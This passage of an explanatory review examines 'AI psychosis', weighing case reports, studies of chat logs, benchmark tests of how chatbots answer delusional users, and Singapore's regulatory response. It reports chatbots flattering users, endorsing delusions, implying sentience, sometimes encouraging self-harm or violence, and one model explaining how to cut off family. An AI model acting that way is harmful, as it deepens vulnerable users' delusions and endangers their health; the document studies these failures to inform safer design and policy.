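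Even if every visible alternative cause is ruled out, sceptics can suggest that the Danish student had a hidden vulnerability. Park describes an experiment in which researchers gave healthy men very large doses of testosterone or a placebo. Of the 50 men who received the full dose, eight became mildly or markedly hypomanic (hypomania is a milder form of mania), and no measurement taken beforehand distinguished them from the others. So an outside influence can push people towards mania even if they have no detectable vulnerability, and a clean family history does not protect them. The eight men presumably differed from the rest in some way that nobody could measure. The student may also have had such a difference, and ChatGPT could still have triggered his episode.

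### If the illness came first

Chong's consultant may already have been manic when he began to spend his nights using ChatGPT, and the same could be true of other patients. A family that finds many strange conversations on a patient's phone may understandably conclude that the conversations made the patient ill.

In López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, who co-wrote the American woman's case report, calls this a "chicken and egg" problem. Heavy chatbot use could be a symptom of the illness, or it could bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Sarma also suggests that a person might have become ill anyway, but the chatbot made it happen sooner or made it worse.

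Some evidence suggests that the illness changes how people use their devices. People with bipolar disorder keep their screens on for longer when they are manic than when their mood is normal, according to *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders*. *Harnessing Internet Search Data as a Potential Tool for Medical Diagnosis* describes a study of 20 people who gave researchers their Google searches from before their first hospital stay for psychosis. Three quarters of them had searched for delusional ideas. Few people would say that Google caused those ideas, and some of these patients might have typed them into ChatGPT if it had been available.

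Other findings fit less well. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* describes a year-long study in which only missed incoming calls and unanswered outgoing calls helped to identify a coming manic episode, and results across such studies are inconsistent. *Identifying emerging mental illness utilizing search engine activity* compared people who later entered a psychiatric hospital with healthy volunteers, and the volunteers had searched more than twice as much over the year. Early illness does not reliably make people use their devices more. These studies also concern phones and search engines, and people may use a chatbot that answers at length differently.

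The reverse explanation fits the 19-year-old very well, since he believed he was receiving coded messages before he found Noah. It also fits the London man, whose drug-fuelled mania caused racing thoughts and six nearly sleepless nights, giving him more to type and more time to type it. The American woman was hospitalized so soon after her first questions that it is hard to tell from her log whether her chatbot use was a cause or a symptom.

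The Danish student's case is the hardest to explain this way. He slept normally, and over weeks he moved from ordinary tasks to a diary and then to a cosmic resistance movement. Nothing in the published timeline points to mania before he uploaded 200 pages of diary for a psychological assessment. The upload may itself have been an early sign that something was wrong, but a stressed student might also do that out of curiosity.

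A chatbot can still harm a patient who was already ill. Sleep loss can trigger mania as well as result from it, so a man whose mild mania keeps him up until 2 a.m. may stay up until 6 a.m. talking to a chatbot and be much more manic the next day. Similarly, the 19-year-old's missed doses could have prolonged a psychosis that initially had nothing to do with Noah.

### What one patient's history can establish

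Some facts in these cases are well established. Doctors have read the encouraging replies ChatGPT sent to people who were psychotic or becoming so, and the London man cited its advice when he refused treatment. A single well-documented case is enough to show that such things happen and to give psychiatrists reason to ask other patients about chatbots.

A single patient can occasionally establish a cause too. Park describes a Parkinson's patient whose hypomania appeared and disappeared as doctors switched electrical stimulation between different contacts in the brain. The doctors could repeat the switch without changing anything else. They could not ethically do the same with a chatbot, because they would have to expose a recovered patient to repeated delusional conversations to see whether the psychosis returned.

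Without that kind of repetition, coincidence is hard to rule out. Suppose 10 million people in their twenties use chatbots for hours a day, and 30 in every 100,000 people of that age have a first episode of psychosis or mania each year. About 3,000 of these heavy users would fall ill every year even if chatbots were harmless, and some of them would have no family history, no drug use and very strange chat logs. Their logs would look the same as those of people whom a chatbot had made ill, because a chatbot that agrees with nearly everyone would agree with them too.

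Journals and newspapers would naturally pick the most striking of those 3,000. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) make the same point about selection in *Characterizing the spiral*, and add that nobody knows how many intensive users come to no harm. They conclude that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. Morrin also co-wrote the London case report, so this conclusion comes from someone who accepts that such patients exist. The conclusion probably holds for the Danish student too, though his case comes closest to showing causation.

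The Danish student's future health may reveal more about his case than rereading his chat log would. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl who exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. The chatbot told her she had supernatural powers, and she became manic. About two months after she first came to hospital, she became depressed and her doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder, which made a family history of mood disorder look more important. The Danish student had no symptoms at his last reported check, seven months after he left hospital, but most people who have one manic episode eventually have another mood episode. If he has one in a year when he hardly uses a chatbot, an underlying bipolar disorder will look like the better explanation for the first. If he stays well through ten years of ordinary stress, the case against ChatGPT will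 be much stronger than it is now.

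## How chatbots respond to delusional statements

Researchers can test chatbots far more freely than they can test patients, because they can send a chatbot the same message repeatedly. These tests measure how readily chatbots go along with delusional ideas. They show much less about how the replies affect users, which researchers have had to study through chat logs and mathematical models.

### Single messages to ChatGPT

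For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (2026), Shen, Hamati, Girgis and colleagues wrote 79 messages that a person with psychotic symptoms might send to ChatGPT. They based the messages on a standard interview for detecting early signs of psychosis. The messages covered suspiciousness, grandiosity, perceptual disturbances and disorganised thoughts, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026). The team also wrote 79 ordinary messages of similar length and language for comparison.

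On 28 and 29 August 2025, the team sent every message to three versions of ChatGPT: GPT-5 Auto (then the default for paying users), GPT-4o (the previous default) and the free version. Two clinicians rated the 474 replies as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate. They worked blind, which should have kept them from favouring one version, but psychotic messages are easy to recognise.

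The team reported its results as odds ratios, which here divide the odds of a worse rating for psychotic messages by the odds for ordinary ones. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 5% chance means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

| Version | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Poor replies to psychotic messages, if 5% of replies to ordinary messages were poor |
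|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 43 | 18 to 113 | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 6 to 37 | 43% |
| GPT-5 Auto | 9 | 4 to 21 | 32% |

The 5% in the last column is an assumption, but it is reasonable because the clinicians rated most replies to ordinary messages as completely appropriate, according to NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology*. If it is right, the free version would give poor replies to psychotic messages 14 times as often as to ordinary ones, which is still bad but far less than 43 times.

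The intervals are wide because there were only 79 messages of each kind. The intervals for the free version and GPT-5 Auto overlap slightly. However, when the team analysed all the replies together, GPT-5 Auto's ratio was about a third of the free version's, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.68, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The free version's ratio in that analysis was 26, which is why some accounts of the study give 26 and others 43.

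A good reply has to recognise the psychosis, avoid reinforcing it, convey urgency and point to help, so a poor rating does not necessarily mean that ChatGPT endorsed a delusion. The team plans to assess these criteria separately in later work. In an exploratory analysis, ChatGPT gave worse replies to grandiose or disorganised messages than to those expressing other delusional ideas. If that finding holds up, someone like Chong's consultant, who thought he was a god, would have been especially likely to get a bad answer.

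Each message in this test stood alone, whereas the patients in the case reports exchanged hundreds of messages with a chatbot. A chatbot that responds well to a strange opening message might still go along with a delusion by the hundredth. A test of single replies would also miss the problem Sim described, in which reasonable answers did harm through repetition.

### The chat logs of 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers real conversations from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. Dupré (2026) reported on the study for Futurism in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*.

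The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 "codes", each describing something a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing a suicidal thought or claiming to be conscious. There were too many messages to code by hand, so a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored how well each code fitted each message, using the three previous messages as context. The researchers checked 560 messages themselves, and the model matched their majority judgement 78% of the time. It did worse on some rare codes. Two researchers read all 133 messages that the model had flagged for violent thoughts and rejected 51 of them.

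By this method, 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5%. One told a user that an idea was the kind "that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". The paper's overall figure for sycophancy is over 70% in one place and over 80% in another. Both figures probably overstate the flattery, because the category includes summarising what the user has just said, which a good therapist also does.

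Romance and claims of sentience often went together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached to the chatbot may have written more.

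The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help after 56% of these, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10%. They discouraged violence after only about 17% of the 82 messages about harming others. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged violence, a third of cases in one passage and 17% in another. The second may be a mistake, since it matches the figure for discouraging violence.

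These percentages describe an extreme group. The participants volunteered because they felt harmed, many came through a support group called the Human Line Project, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. Someone who told GPT-4o about a secret mission and then lost interest would not be in the sample. The study also has no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, whom GPT-4o may have flattered just as often.

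In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, 102 of the 185 reports clearly described delusions, and the chatbot validated the delusion in 50 of those. The true share could be higher, because people wrote these accounts from memory and may have left out the chatbot's replies.

### The proposed feedback loop

The loop that Dohnány and colleagues propose starts with a belief that the user already holds. Olisaeloka and colleagues begin the story earlier, with ordinary use. Their two accounts combine into six steps, for which the evidence varies a good deal:

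1. A person uses a chatbot for routine tasks, comes to trust it and moves on to personal matters. Individual cases show this, including that of the Danish student who went on to upload his diary.
2. The person mentions an unusual idea, perhaps because a chatbot seems unlikely to judge it. The logs contain thousands of such messages, but the reason for them is a hypothesis.
3. The chatbot agrees, or adds to the idea. Researchers have observed this many times, both in tests and in real conversations.
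4. The person becomes more certain. This is the central hypothesis. Patients' accounts fit it, but the studies of chat logs did not measure anyone's conviction before and after a reply.
5. The person's bolder messages become part of the text that the chatbot continues, and its next replies go further. Experiments have shown this in some models.
6. The person withdraws from people who might disagree, and relies on the chatbot to judge what is real. Families have reported this, but withdrawal is also an early symptom of psychosis, so the chatbot's part in it is a hypothesis.

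*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for the fifth step. One researcher held a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 while posing as "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually becomes convinced that the world is a computer simulation. The team then sent other models the same test messages, preceded by none of this conversation, its first 50 turns or all of it. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average risk in GPT-4o's replies rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with 50 turns and 2.12 with the full conversation.

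Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, avoided this loop, however, and took more steps to protect the user when they had the longer history. They seem to have used the earlier conversation as evidence that something was wrong, whereas GPT-4o continued the story.

Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations of ten turns each to test whether a user and a chatbot can increase each other's paranoia. One copy of the model GPT-4o-mini played an employee with some degree of paranoia, and another played the chatbot. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. But the team had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and a language model playing a paranoid employee may not react as a frightened person would. The researchers describe many aspects of their proposal as speculative.

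### Whether the chatbot influences the user

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the fourth step in the same collection of real chat logs. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, and built a statistical model that predicts each label from the earlier ones. The model fitted the conversations worse when they removed the chatbot's influence on the user, and the difference was far larger than chance would explain.

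Delusional messages from the user strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's delusional messages had a weaker initial effect on the user that lasted longer. Overall, the chatbot influenced itself most. On average, its own earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion, and raised the user's odds of endorsing one by about half. Once a chatbot had endorsed an idea, it tended to keep endorsing it. Mehta and colleagues therefore want companies to test both whether a chatbot avoids bad replies and whether it can recover after giving one.

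A chatbot's replies can help to predict a user's next message without influencing it. For example, a man who has not slept for two nights might be becoming more deluded by the hour. If the chatbot's replies echo his messages, they help to predict what he will write next, even if he barely reads them.

Labelling errors could have a similar effect. The labelling program missed about one in five of the user messages that human raters considered delusional. If it misses a user's delusional message but catches the chatbot's agreement with it, the user's next delusional message will look like a response to the chatbot. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge the problems of hidden causes and labelling errors.

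### What ten agreeing replies are worth

Agreement can mislead even a careful person who overestimates how much it is worth. In an invented example, a woman thinks there is a 1% chance that she has discovered a new law of physics, which means odds of 1 to 99. She describes the idea to a chatbot, and it agrees with her. The standard method for revising a belief, Bayes' rule, tells her to multiply her odds by this ratio:

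chance that the chatbot agrees if the idea is true ÷ chance that it agrees if the idea is false

Suppose a user thinks her idea has a 1% chance of being true, and that the chatbot would agree with her 90% of the time if she were right and 60% of the time if she were wrong. Its agreement is weak evidence, because it is just 1.5 times as likely if she is right. It would be sensible for her to raise her estimate to about 1.5%.

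She then rephrases the question nine times, and the chatbot agrees each time. If she treats all ten replies as independent evidence, she multiplies her odds by 1.5 ten times. This raises them about 58-fold, to 58 to 99, and her confidence to about 37%. Ten more agreeing replies would raise it to 97%.

The replies are not independent, though, because the same chatbot wrote them all, with its earlier agreement as part of its input. If the last nine only repeat the first, they add no evidence, and her belief should still be at 1.5%. She may also be wrong about how often the chatbot agrees with false ideas. If it would agree 90% of the time whether or not the idea were true, the ratio is 90 ÷ 90, or 1, and her belief should stay at 1%.

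Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar process in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. The simulated user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, she states one of the claims, more often the one she finds likelier, and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. She takes the evidence at face value and multiplies her odds by 1.5 in favour of the claim it supports. An impartial chatbot picks the evidence at random, while a sycophantic one picks or invents whatever best supports the claim she has just stated.

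With the impartial chatbot, the user almost never became 99% sure of the false claim. With a chatbot that was sycophantic in every reply, she became that sure in half of the simulations, because the outcome depended on which claim she happened to voice first. Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence helped, but it could still mislead her by choosing which true facts to mention. Warning her about sycophancy also helped her see through a chatbot that flattered her constantly, but one that flattered her only some of the time could still fool her.

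Sycophancy is a cause within this simulation, because the researchers varied it while keeping everything else the same. The result may not carry over to psychosis, because the simulated user starts out 50% confident in the false belief. Someone who started at 1% would at first voice the sensible view 99 times out of 100, and a sycophantic chatbot would agree with it. The simulation explains how an undecided person could become certain better than it explains how a man could come to believe he is a god. For that to happen, he would have to keep returning to a very unlikely idea, as people in the early stages of psychosis often do.

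### GPT-4o and OpenAI's changes

Nicholls and colleagues recount that OpenAI withdrew an especially sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025 after widespread criticism, and retired the model in 2026. They add that people seldom reported delusions linked to GPT-4o until about a year after its release, by which time successive updates had made it more sycophantic. Growing press attention could also explain the timing of these reports, as it could for the Vanderbilt cases.

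Nicholls and colleagues tested the original 2024 release of GPT-4o, without the update that was later withdrawn. It praised the user only mildly and was the least warm of the five models they compared, but it still tended to accept whatever the user wrote. When the user's first message described a malevolent being in his mirror, GPT-4o suggested contacting a paranormal investigator. Removing compliments from a chatbot may therefore not stop it from accepting delusional statements.

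With advice from more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to recognise distress and guide people towards help. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports a 65% to 80% reduction in replies that fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI also began transferring sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and reminding users to take breaks during long sessions.

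In OpenAI's automated tests on conversations involving psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, the updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 92% of the time, up from 27% for the earlier GPT-5, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. The improvement was smaller in a comparison with GPT-4o, with 39% fewer undesired replies in mental health conversations, according to Neowin's *OpenAI says GPT-5 can recognize and respond to mental health crises*.

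The rise from 27% to 92% probably exaggerates the change. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the older model was bound to score poorly, and the company warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. OpenAI also decided what counted as a good reply. With GPT-5.1, it added tests for delusions, psychosis and mania to its standard pre-release safety checks.

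Shen and colleagues tested GPT-5 five weeks before the October update, so their ninefold odds ratio applies to a version that OpenAI has since changed. Chong's two patients also used ChatGPT before the update, since his column appeared in September 2025. They might have received better answers a few months later, depending on how well the changes work outside OpenAI's own tests.

### Tests of newer models

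Independent tests support OpenAI's claim of improvement, but they also show large differences between companies. Nicholls and colleagues tested five models on 16 December 2025. Human raters scored the risk of each reply from 0 to 3 without knowing which model had written it. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.12 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.26, while GPT-4o averaged 1.51, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 1.60 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast 1.91. When the user, an invented patient, proposed cutting off his family to focus on his "mission", Grok told him how to do it. The scores are based on this one patient and, in nearly every case, a single reply to each message.

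*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead. It took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 people in the same collection and had newer models answer the users' messages in place of the original chatbot. A language model then checked each new reply for the behaviours in the earlier codes.

In these stretches, the original chatbots showed the delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be conscious, at a rate of 86%. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same messages, the rate fell to 50%, even though GPT-4o had written most of the original replies. This is probably mainly because the researchers had deliberately chosen stretches in which the chatbot behaved badly, and a second attempt at the same message often turns out better. The 50% is therefore a fairer comparison for new models, since any of them would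 look good against the 86%.

GPT-5.4 did much better by that standard, at 16%. It also discouraged self-harm or violence in 63% of the relevant replies, compared with 25% for the original chatbots. But Gemini 2.5 Pro showed delusional behaviours at a rate of 64%, and one version of Grok 4.20 at about 70%, both worse than GPT-4o. Newer models were not always safer even within one company, since GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, at 32%.

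Chatbots still responded less safely in longer conversations. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm in a suicidal user 41% of the time, up from 30%. GPT-5.4 also showed more delusional behaviours as the history grew, whereas GPT-5.2 had become safer in the test by Nicholls and colleagues. The two teams tested different versions and measured different things. Lee's conversation also builds steadily towards alarming claims, which may make the danger easier to recognise than in a real conversation that wanders between topics.

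Moore and colleagues caution that a good score does not make a chatbot clinically safe. Their test left out memory features and could not show how a user would have responded to a better reply. GPT-5.1, the OpenAI model that scored the replies, may have given other OpenAI models lenient scores. Companies have since released newer models, so even these August 2026 results may not describe the chatbots people use now.

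Most of these tests also make the user's symptoms fairly obvious. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes a subtler test in which a young person sends a chatbot 25 messages about everyday matters, such as how to reply to a friend's invitation. In one condition, the researchers add a hint of psychosis to every fifth message, starting with the first. In another, they put all five hints in message 21. If a chatbot responds well to the hints together but misses them when they are spread out, it has failed to connect them.

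## What Singapore's government and health services have done

On 27 February 2026, the week before its written answer on "AI-induced psychosis", Singapore's health ministry answered a broader question from Charlene Chen, an MP for Tampines. She asked how the ministry was monitoring teenagers and young adults who use chatbots for counselling, how it was guiding them to qualified help, and what safeguards it was considering.

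Singapore's Ministry of Health replied that it could not track this use because chatbots had become too common. It advised against using one in place of a qualified professional, because general chatbots are not designed to treat mental illness and their replies may do harm in a crisis. It also conceded that "enforcement is not practical".

The ministry is instead trying to compete with chatbots by promoting services that are also anonymous and available at any hour, which it reasoned are the qualities people like in chatbots. Staff at these services can also refer people for further care. The services are national mindline 1771, a 24-hour helpline that also takes WhatsApp messages; mindline.sg, a website with self-assessments and guided exercises; Community Outreach Teams; and CHAT, a service for young people.

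In March 2026, the Singapore Medical Association published *Singapore Mental Health*, an article by Christopher Cheok, the psychiatrist who directs the helpline. Cheok wrote that the helpline had served more than 39,000 users since June 2025 and that mindline.sg had attracted more than a million since 2022. By comparison, the Institute of Policy Studies survey implies that more than 200,000 of Singapore's roughly 3.3 million adult citizens and permanent residents use a chatbot for emotional support or mental health. The ministry gave no evidence that people were switching from chatbots to its services.

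### Why people ask a chatbot first

Some people keep using chatbots because the advice is good. Swapna Verma, who chairs the medical board at IMH, said on CNA's Deep Dive podcast that some patients had consulted a chatbot before they came to therapy, and that some of ChatGPT's advice was surprisingly accurate. The Independent Singapore reported her remarks in a story that the blog theoanews24 reposted. The patients she described had all come to therapy, so they would not include anyone whose chatbot had talked them out of seeing a therapist.

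Verma was also concerned that some people do not know what to ask, and that a chatbot may not connect one question with the next. It may offer a crisis line when a user mentions self-harm, then answer a seemingly unrelated factual question even though the two together suggest danger.

The features that attract people to chatbots can help or harm them, depending on the person. Chatbots are available at any hour, so a shift worker who panics at 3 a.m. can get a breathing exercise at once, but a man who is becoming manic can keep typing until morning. Anonymity may let a woman admit that she hears voices, which she has hidden from her doctor for years, but it also means that nobody in the conversation knows she stopped eating properly last week. In the Danish hospital records, chatbots might have helped nearly as many patients as they might have harmed. A ban would therefore have drawbacks even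 if the government could enforce it.

### The app-store code

The ministry told Chen that safeguards existed for younger users. One is a code of practice for app stores, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's media regulator, brought into force on 31 March 2025. It applies to the stores run by Apple, Google, Huawei, Microsoft and Samsung. According to *New Code of Practice for App Distribution Services*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann, the stores must limit users' exposure to harmful content: sexual content, violence, suicide and self-harm, cyberbullying, content that endangers public health, and content that facilitates vice or organised crime. They must also act on users' reports and submit an annual safety report.

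Encouraging a delusion is not on this list. Bad advice about antipsychotic medication might conceivably count as endangering public health, but that category is a poor fit for a private reply to one person.

The code's methods also fit chatbots poorly. IMDA's consultation draft, *Code of Practice for Online Safety*, requires app stores to review apps before release and act against developers who break the rules. That can work for a gambling app, whose purpose is immediately obvious, but a reviewer who opens a chatbot will probably see a polite and sensible conversation, because much of the trouble appears only after hundreds of messages with a particular user.

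The age checks the ministry mentioned took effect on 1 April 2026. Under IMDA's *Keeping Young Users Safe Online*, app stores must prevent people under 18 from downloading apps the stores themselves rate as unsuitable. They can ask for an identity document, estimate age from a face or voice, or infer it from how someone uses an account. Koh (2026) reported in *App stores to screen for Singapore users under 18* that Google analyses search terms and viewing habits, while Samsung and Huawei ask for a credit card. Microsoft accepts a selfie, an identity document or Singpass, the national digital identity.

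These checks restrict a teenager's use of a chatbot only if the store has rated the app 18+, and even then the teenager may be able to open the chatbot in a web browser. Google has gone further with its own chatbot, Gemini, which doesn't let users under 18 create images and adds fact-checks and sources to its answers. Fact-checking might correct a false claim about a drug, but it would do less for someone like Sim's patient, who could have been frightened by a long series of accurate answers.

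Both of Chong's patients were adults, so age checks would not have affected them. The draft code's reason for treating adults and children differently is that adults can control which apps they install, while children need more protection. That principle is fair for most apps, but it works less well for adults with psychosis, who can lose the ability to judge whether an app is harming them.

### The framework for developers

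The ministry also said that developers were "expected to comply" with a second document, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024). IMDA issued it with the AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA had set up to develop tools for testing AI. The framework sets out good practice for companies that train models, build products on them or host them. Although the ministry used the word "expected", the framework is a set of recommendations and creates no offence or penalty.

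The framework's recommendations cover nine subjects, including data, security, testing and incident reporting, but delusions are not one of them. Its most relevant suggestion is that governments and companies teach people to use chatbots safely and warn them against "anthropomorphising" AI, or treating it as a person.

The foundation recommends a starting set of safety tests for factual accuracy, robustness, bias, toxic language and data governance. A chatbot could do well on all of these and still tell a sleepless user that he is on the edge of a great discovery. The researchers who measured delusional replies had to build their own tests, and the foundation's recommendations could still help if it added similar tests to its set.

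The framework also encourages companies to report serious incidents, but does not specify which incidents are serious enough. It cites as a reference point the European Union's AI Act, which requires makers of high-risk systems to report a malfunction that leads "directly or indirectly" to serious damage to someone's health. If Singapore adopted that definition for chatbots, a company would have to decide whether its product had led to a user's stay in a psychiatric hospital, which psychiatrists who have read the complete chat logs find hard to do. A lower threshold, such as any hospital admission in which a doctor suspects that a chatbot played a part, would produce more reports and more false alarms, but would also give the health ministry cases to count.

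The framework's advice on reinforcement learning from human feedback is now outdated. The foundation describes the method as a way to make a model's output safer. It often does this, but it can also encourage sycophancy. The foundation notes elsewhere that the method has limitations, but does not mention sycophancy.

### Labels for chatbots

On 20 July 2026, Singapore's IMDA released its voluntary Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots, and gave "risks to mentally vulnerable users" as one of its reasons for starting with chatbots. Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026) describes the main recommendation, a single plain-language page covering what the chatbot can and cannot do, how the company keeps it safe and reliable, how it uses personal data, and where users can report concerns. Google and Meta are among the companies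 that intend to refer to the guidelines over the following year.

Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, compared the card to a medicine label. Unlike the card, a medicine label is mandatory, and its list of side effects is based largely on trials and years of reports from doctors. No one has run comparable trials of chatbots, and nobody knows how many hours of use are too many.

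The card would be more useful if it included test results such as those from *DelusionEval*, which differed widely between companies. A psychiatrist whose patient refuses to give up chatbots could use the results to suggest a safer one. But a company whose chatbot scored badly is unlikely to disclose the result voluntarily. In September the MP Cassandra Lee asked whether the government was considering compulsory disclosures for sensitive uses such as healthcare, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026).

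The European Union went further on 31 August, when it placed ChatGPT under its strictest online safety rules (Chee, 2026, *EU landmark rules for ChatGPT give Singapore the blueprint*). Many of the measures Chee describes concern children, but very large services must also assess and reduce the risks their systems create, which could include a sycophantic chatbot's effect on adults. Dirk Hartung, a law professor at Singapore Management University, argues that companies will find it hard to claim they cannot offer the same protections in Singapore.

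The Online Safety Commission, Singapore's newest regulator, is less well suited to the problem. It opened in June 2026 and helps victims of online harm, such as people whose former partners have posted intimate photographs of them, by ordering the removal of content. A man whose chatbot has told him he is enlightened has nothing online for the commission to remove, and he probably does not consider himself a victim.

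### HealthHub's entry on "AI psychosis"

The government also advises the public directly through HealthHub, which defines AI psychosis as a phenomenon in which people develop psychotic symptoms after spending excessive time with chatbots, and even form strong emotional bonds with them. It lists the symptoms as paranoia, delusions and hallucinations.

This sounds more certain than the ministry's answer of 4 March that AI psychosis was "not an established clinical diagnosis". The two statements are compatible, since a phenomenon need not be a diagnosis. But the entry comes directly after one on schizophrenia, under a matching heading, so a reader could easily think AI psychosis is a separate illness. The words "develop" and "after" also suggest that the chatbot use came first and caused the harm, whereas the ministry spoke only of disturbances "potentially related" to heavy use.

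HealthHub is more careful later in the entry, where it explains that people who already live with psychosis are among those drawn to companion chatbots, and that relying on one can reinforce a person's fears or delusions. This describes chatbots as amplifying symptoms, which is closer to what the Vanderbilt team found in most of its cases. The entry ends with a disclaimer that AI psychosis is an emerging concern and needs more research. HealthHub could make its definition consistent with the rest of the entry by referring to symptoms that "appear or worsen alongside" heavy chatbot use.

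It tells people to seek immediate help if they have any of these signs:

- they spend countless hours with the chatbot, often in isolation;
- they feel an overwhelming urge to consult it and let its replies direct their decisions;
- they have delusions, such as a strong belief that the program is alive, or hear voices;
- their mood swings rapidly between elation, irritability and depression;
- they neglect eating, drinking or other basic needs.

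The last three signs deserve prompt attention whatever the cause, so a family can act without first deciding whether the chatbot is to blame. The first sign is much less specific, since a lonely student who talks to a chatbot all weekend may need company more than an urgent psychiatric assessment. Believing that a chatbot is sentient is also an uncertain sign, because some healthy people think it possible. The deciding factor on Girgis's scale is whether the person can still doubt it.

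HealthHub addresses its list to people with symptoms, who may be the last to recognise them. Chong gave his warning signs to patients' families for that reason. HealthHub's list also omits medication. Chong's patient with schizophrenia felt well when he asked ChatGPT about stopping his treatment, and he might have had none of the five signs. HealthHub could cover his case by telling people to ask their doctor before they act on a chatbot's advice about medication.

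### When software counts as a medical device

Nur Hani Zainal, a clinical psychologist at the National University of Singapore, explains in The Straits Times' *Your first responder for mental health could be a chatbot, with limits* (2025) that Singapore regulates software as a medical device when its maker claims it has a clinical function.

The Health Sciences Authority regulates medical devices. A company that sells a chatbot app as a treatment for insomnia has to satisfy the regulator because it claims to treat a medical condition. If another company uses the same language model in a general assistant for writing emails and planning holidays, its product may well fall outside the rules because the company does not claim to treat insomnia, even if thousands of customers ask about it every night.

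The ministry told Parliament that chatbots "are not designed to address mental health issues". It meant this as a warning to users, but it is also why the device rules may not apply to chatbots.

A good argument for going by the maker's claims is that people will discuss their health with almost any program that answers, and a regulator could not assess every product that somebody uses as a therapist. Companies also update general chatbots so often that an approval of one version might soon be out of date. The drawback is that a small company with a carefully tested therapy app can face more scrutiny than a large one whose general chatbot far more people use for the same purpose.

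Cheok calls the market for mental health apps "a free-for-all". He writes that app stores offer thousands of them, most without clinical validation, while the US regulator has approved fewer than ten digital treatments for mental health. Two apps developed in Singapore, AmDTx and HOPES, are in clinical trials. His article also mentions anecdotal reports that AI can induce psychotic states, but he describes no cases of his own.

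### Zainal's proposal

Zainal wants Singapore to close this gap with a standard for mental health chatbots. A chatbot would be allowed to teach simple skills, explain common problems and encourage people to seek help, but not to diagnose anyone or manage a crisis. If it detected serious distress, it would pass the user to a trained person within minutes. The organisation offering it would publish figures on how often the chatbot missed a risk, how quickly users reached a human, how many stopped using it in the first week, and whether results differed by age or language.

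She bases the human role on trials of cognitive behavioural therapy delivered over the internet, in which people guided by a coach or clinician benefited more, and for longer, than those who worked alone. These trials are good evidence for guided therapy programmes but weaker evidence about psychosis, because a structured course on managing worry differs greatly from an open-ended conversation with ChatGPT about whether the world is real.

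Zainal proposed the standard for tools designed for mental health, such as the chatbot on mindline.sg that leads users through short exercises. Chong's patients used ChatGPT, so the standard would have helped them only if the government had also applied it to general chatbots.

That would create a lot of work for whoever answered the calls. The Institute of Policy Studies survey suggests that about 2.1 million adult citizens and permanent residents use chatbots. If OpenAI's weekly estimate of 0.07% for possible psychosis or mania applied to them, nearly 1,500 people would be flagged each week, many of them wrongly. The national helpline has been gaining about 1,000 users a week, so it would need more than twice its present capacity to take these cases too, and more still for calls about suicide and self-harm.

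### Whether referral, warnings and questions help

No one appears to have tested any of these measures in a trial of people with chatbot-linked psychosis, so the evidence has to come from related research and individual cases.

Referral has the best evidence behind it, if it leads to specialist treatment. Randomised trials in several countries have found that people in a first episode of psychosis do better in specialised early intervention services than in ordinary care, at least for the first year or two. Singapore's Early Psychosis Intervention Programme is one such service, and has case managers, psychologists and peer-support specialists as well as psychiatrists. The weak point is getting people into treatment. Cheok's figures count users, but do not show how many had early psychosis or how many of those reached a psychiatrist.

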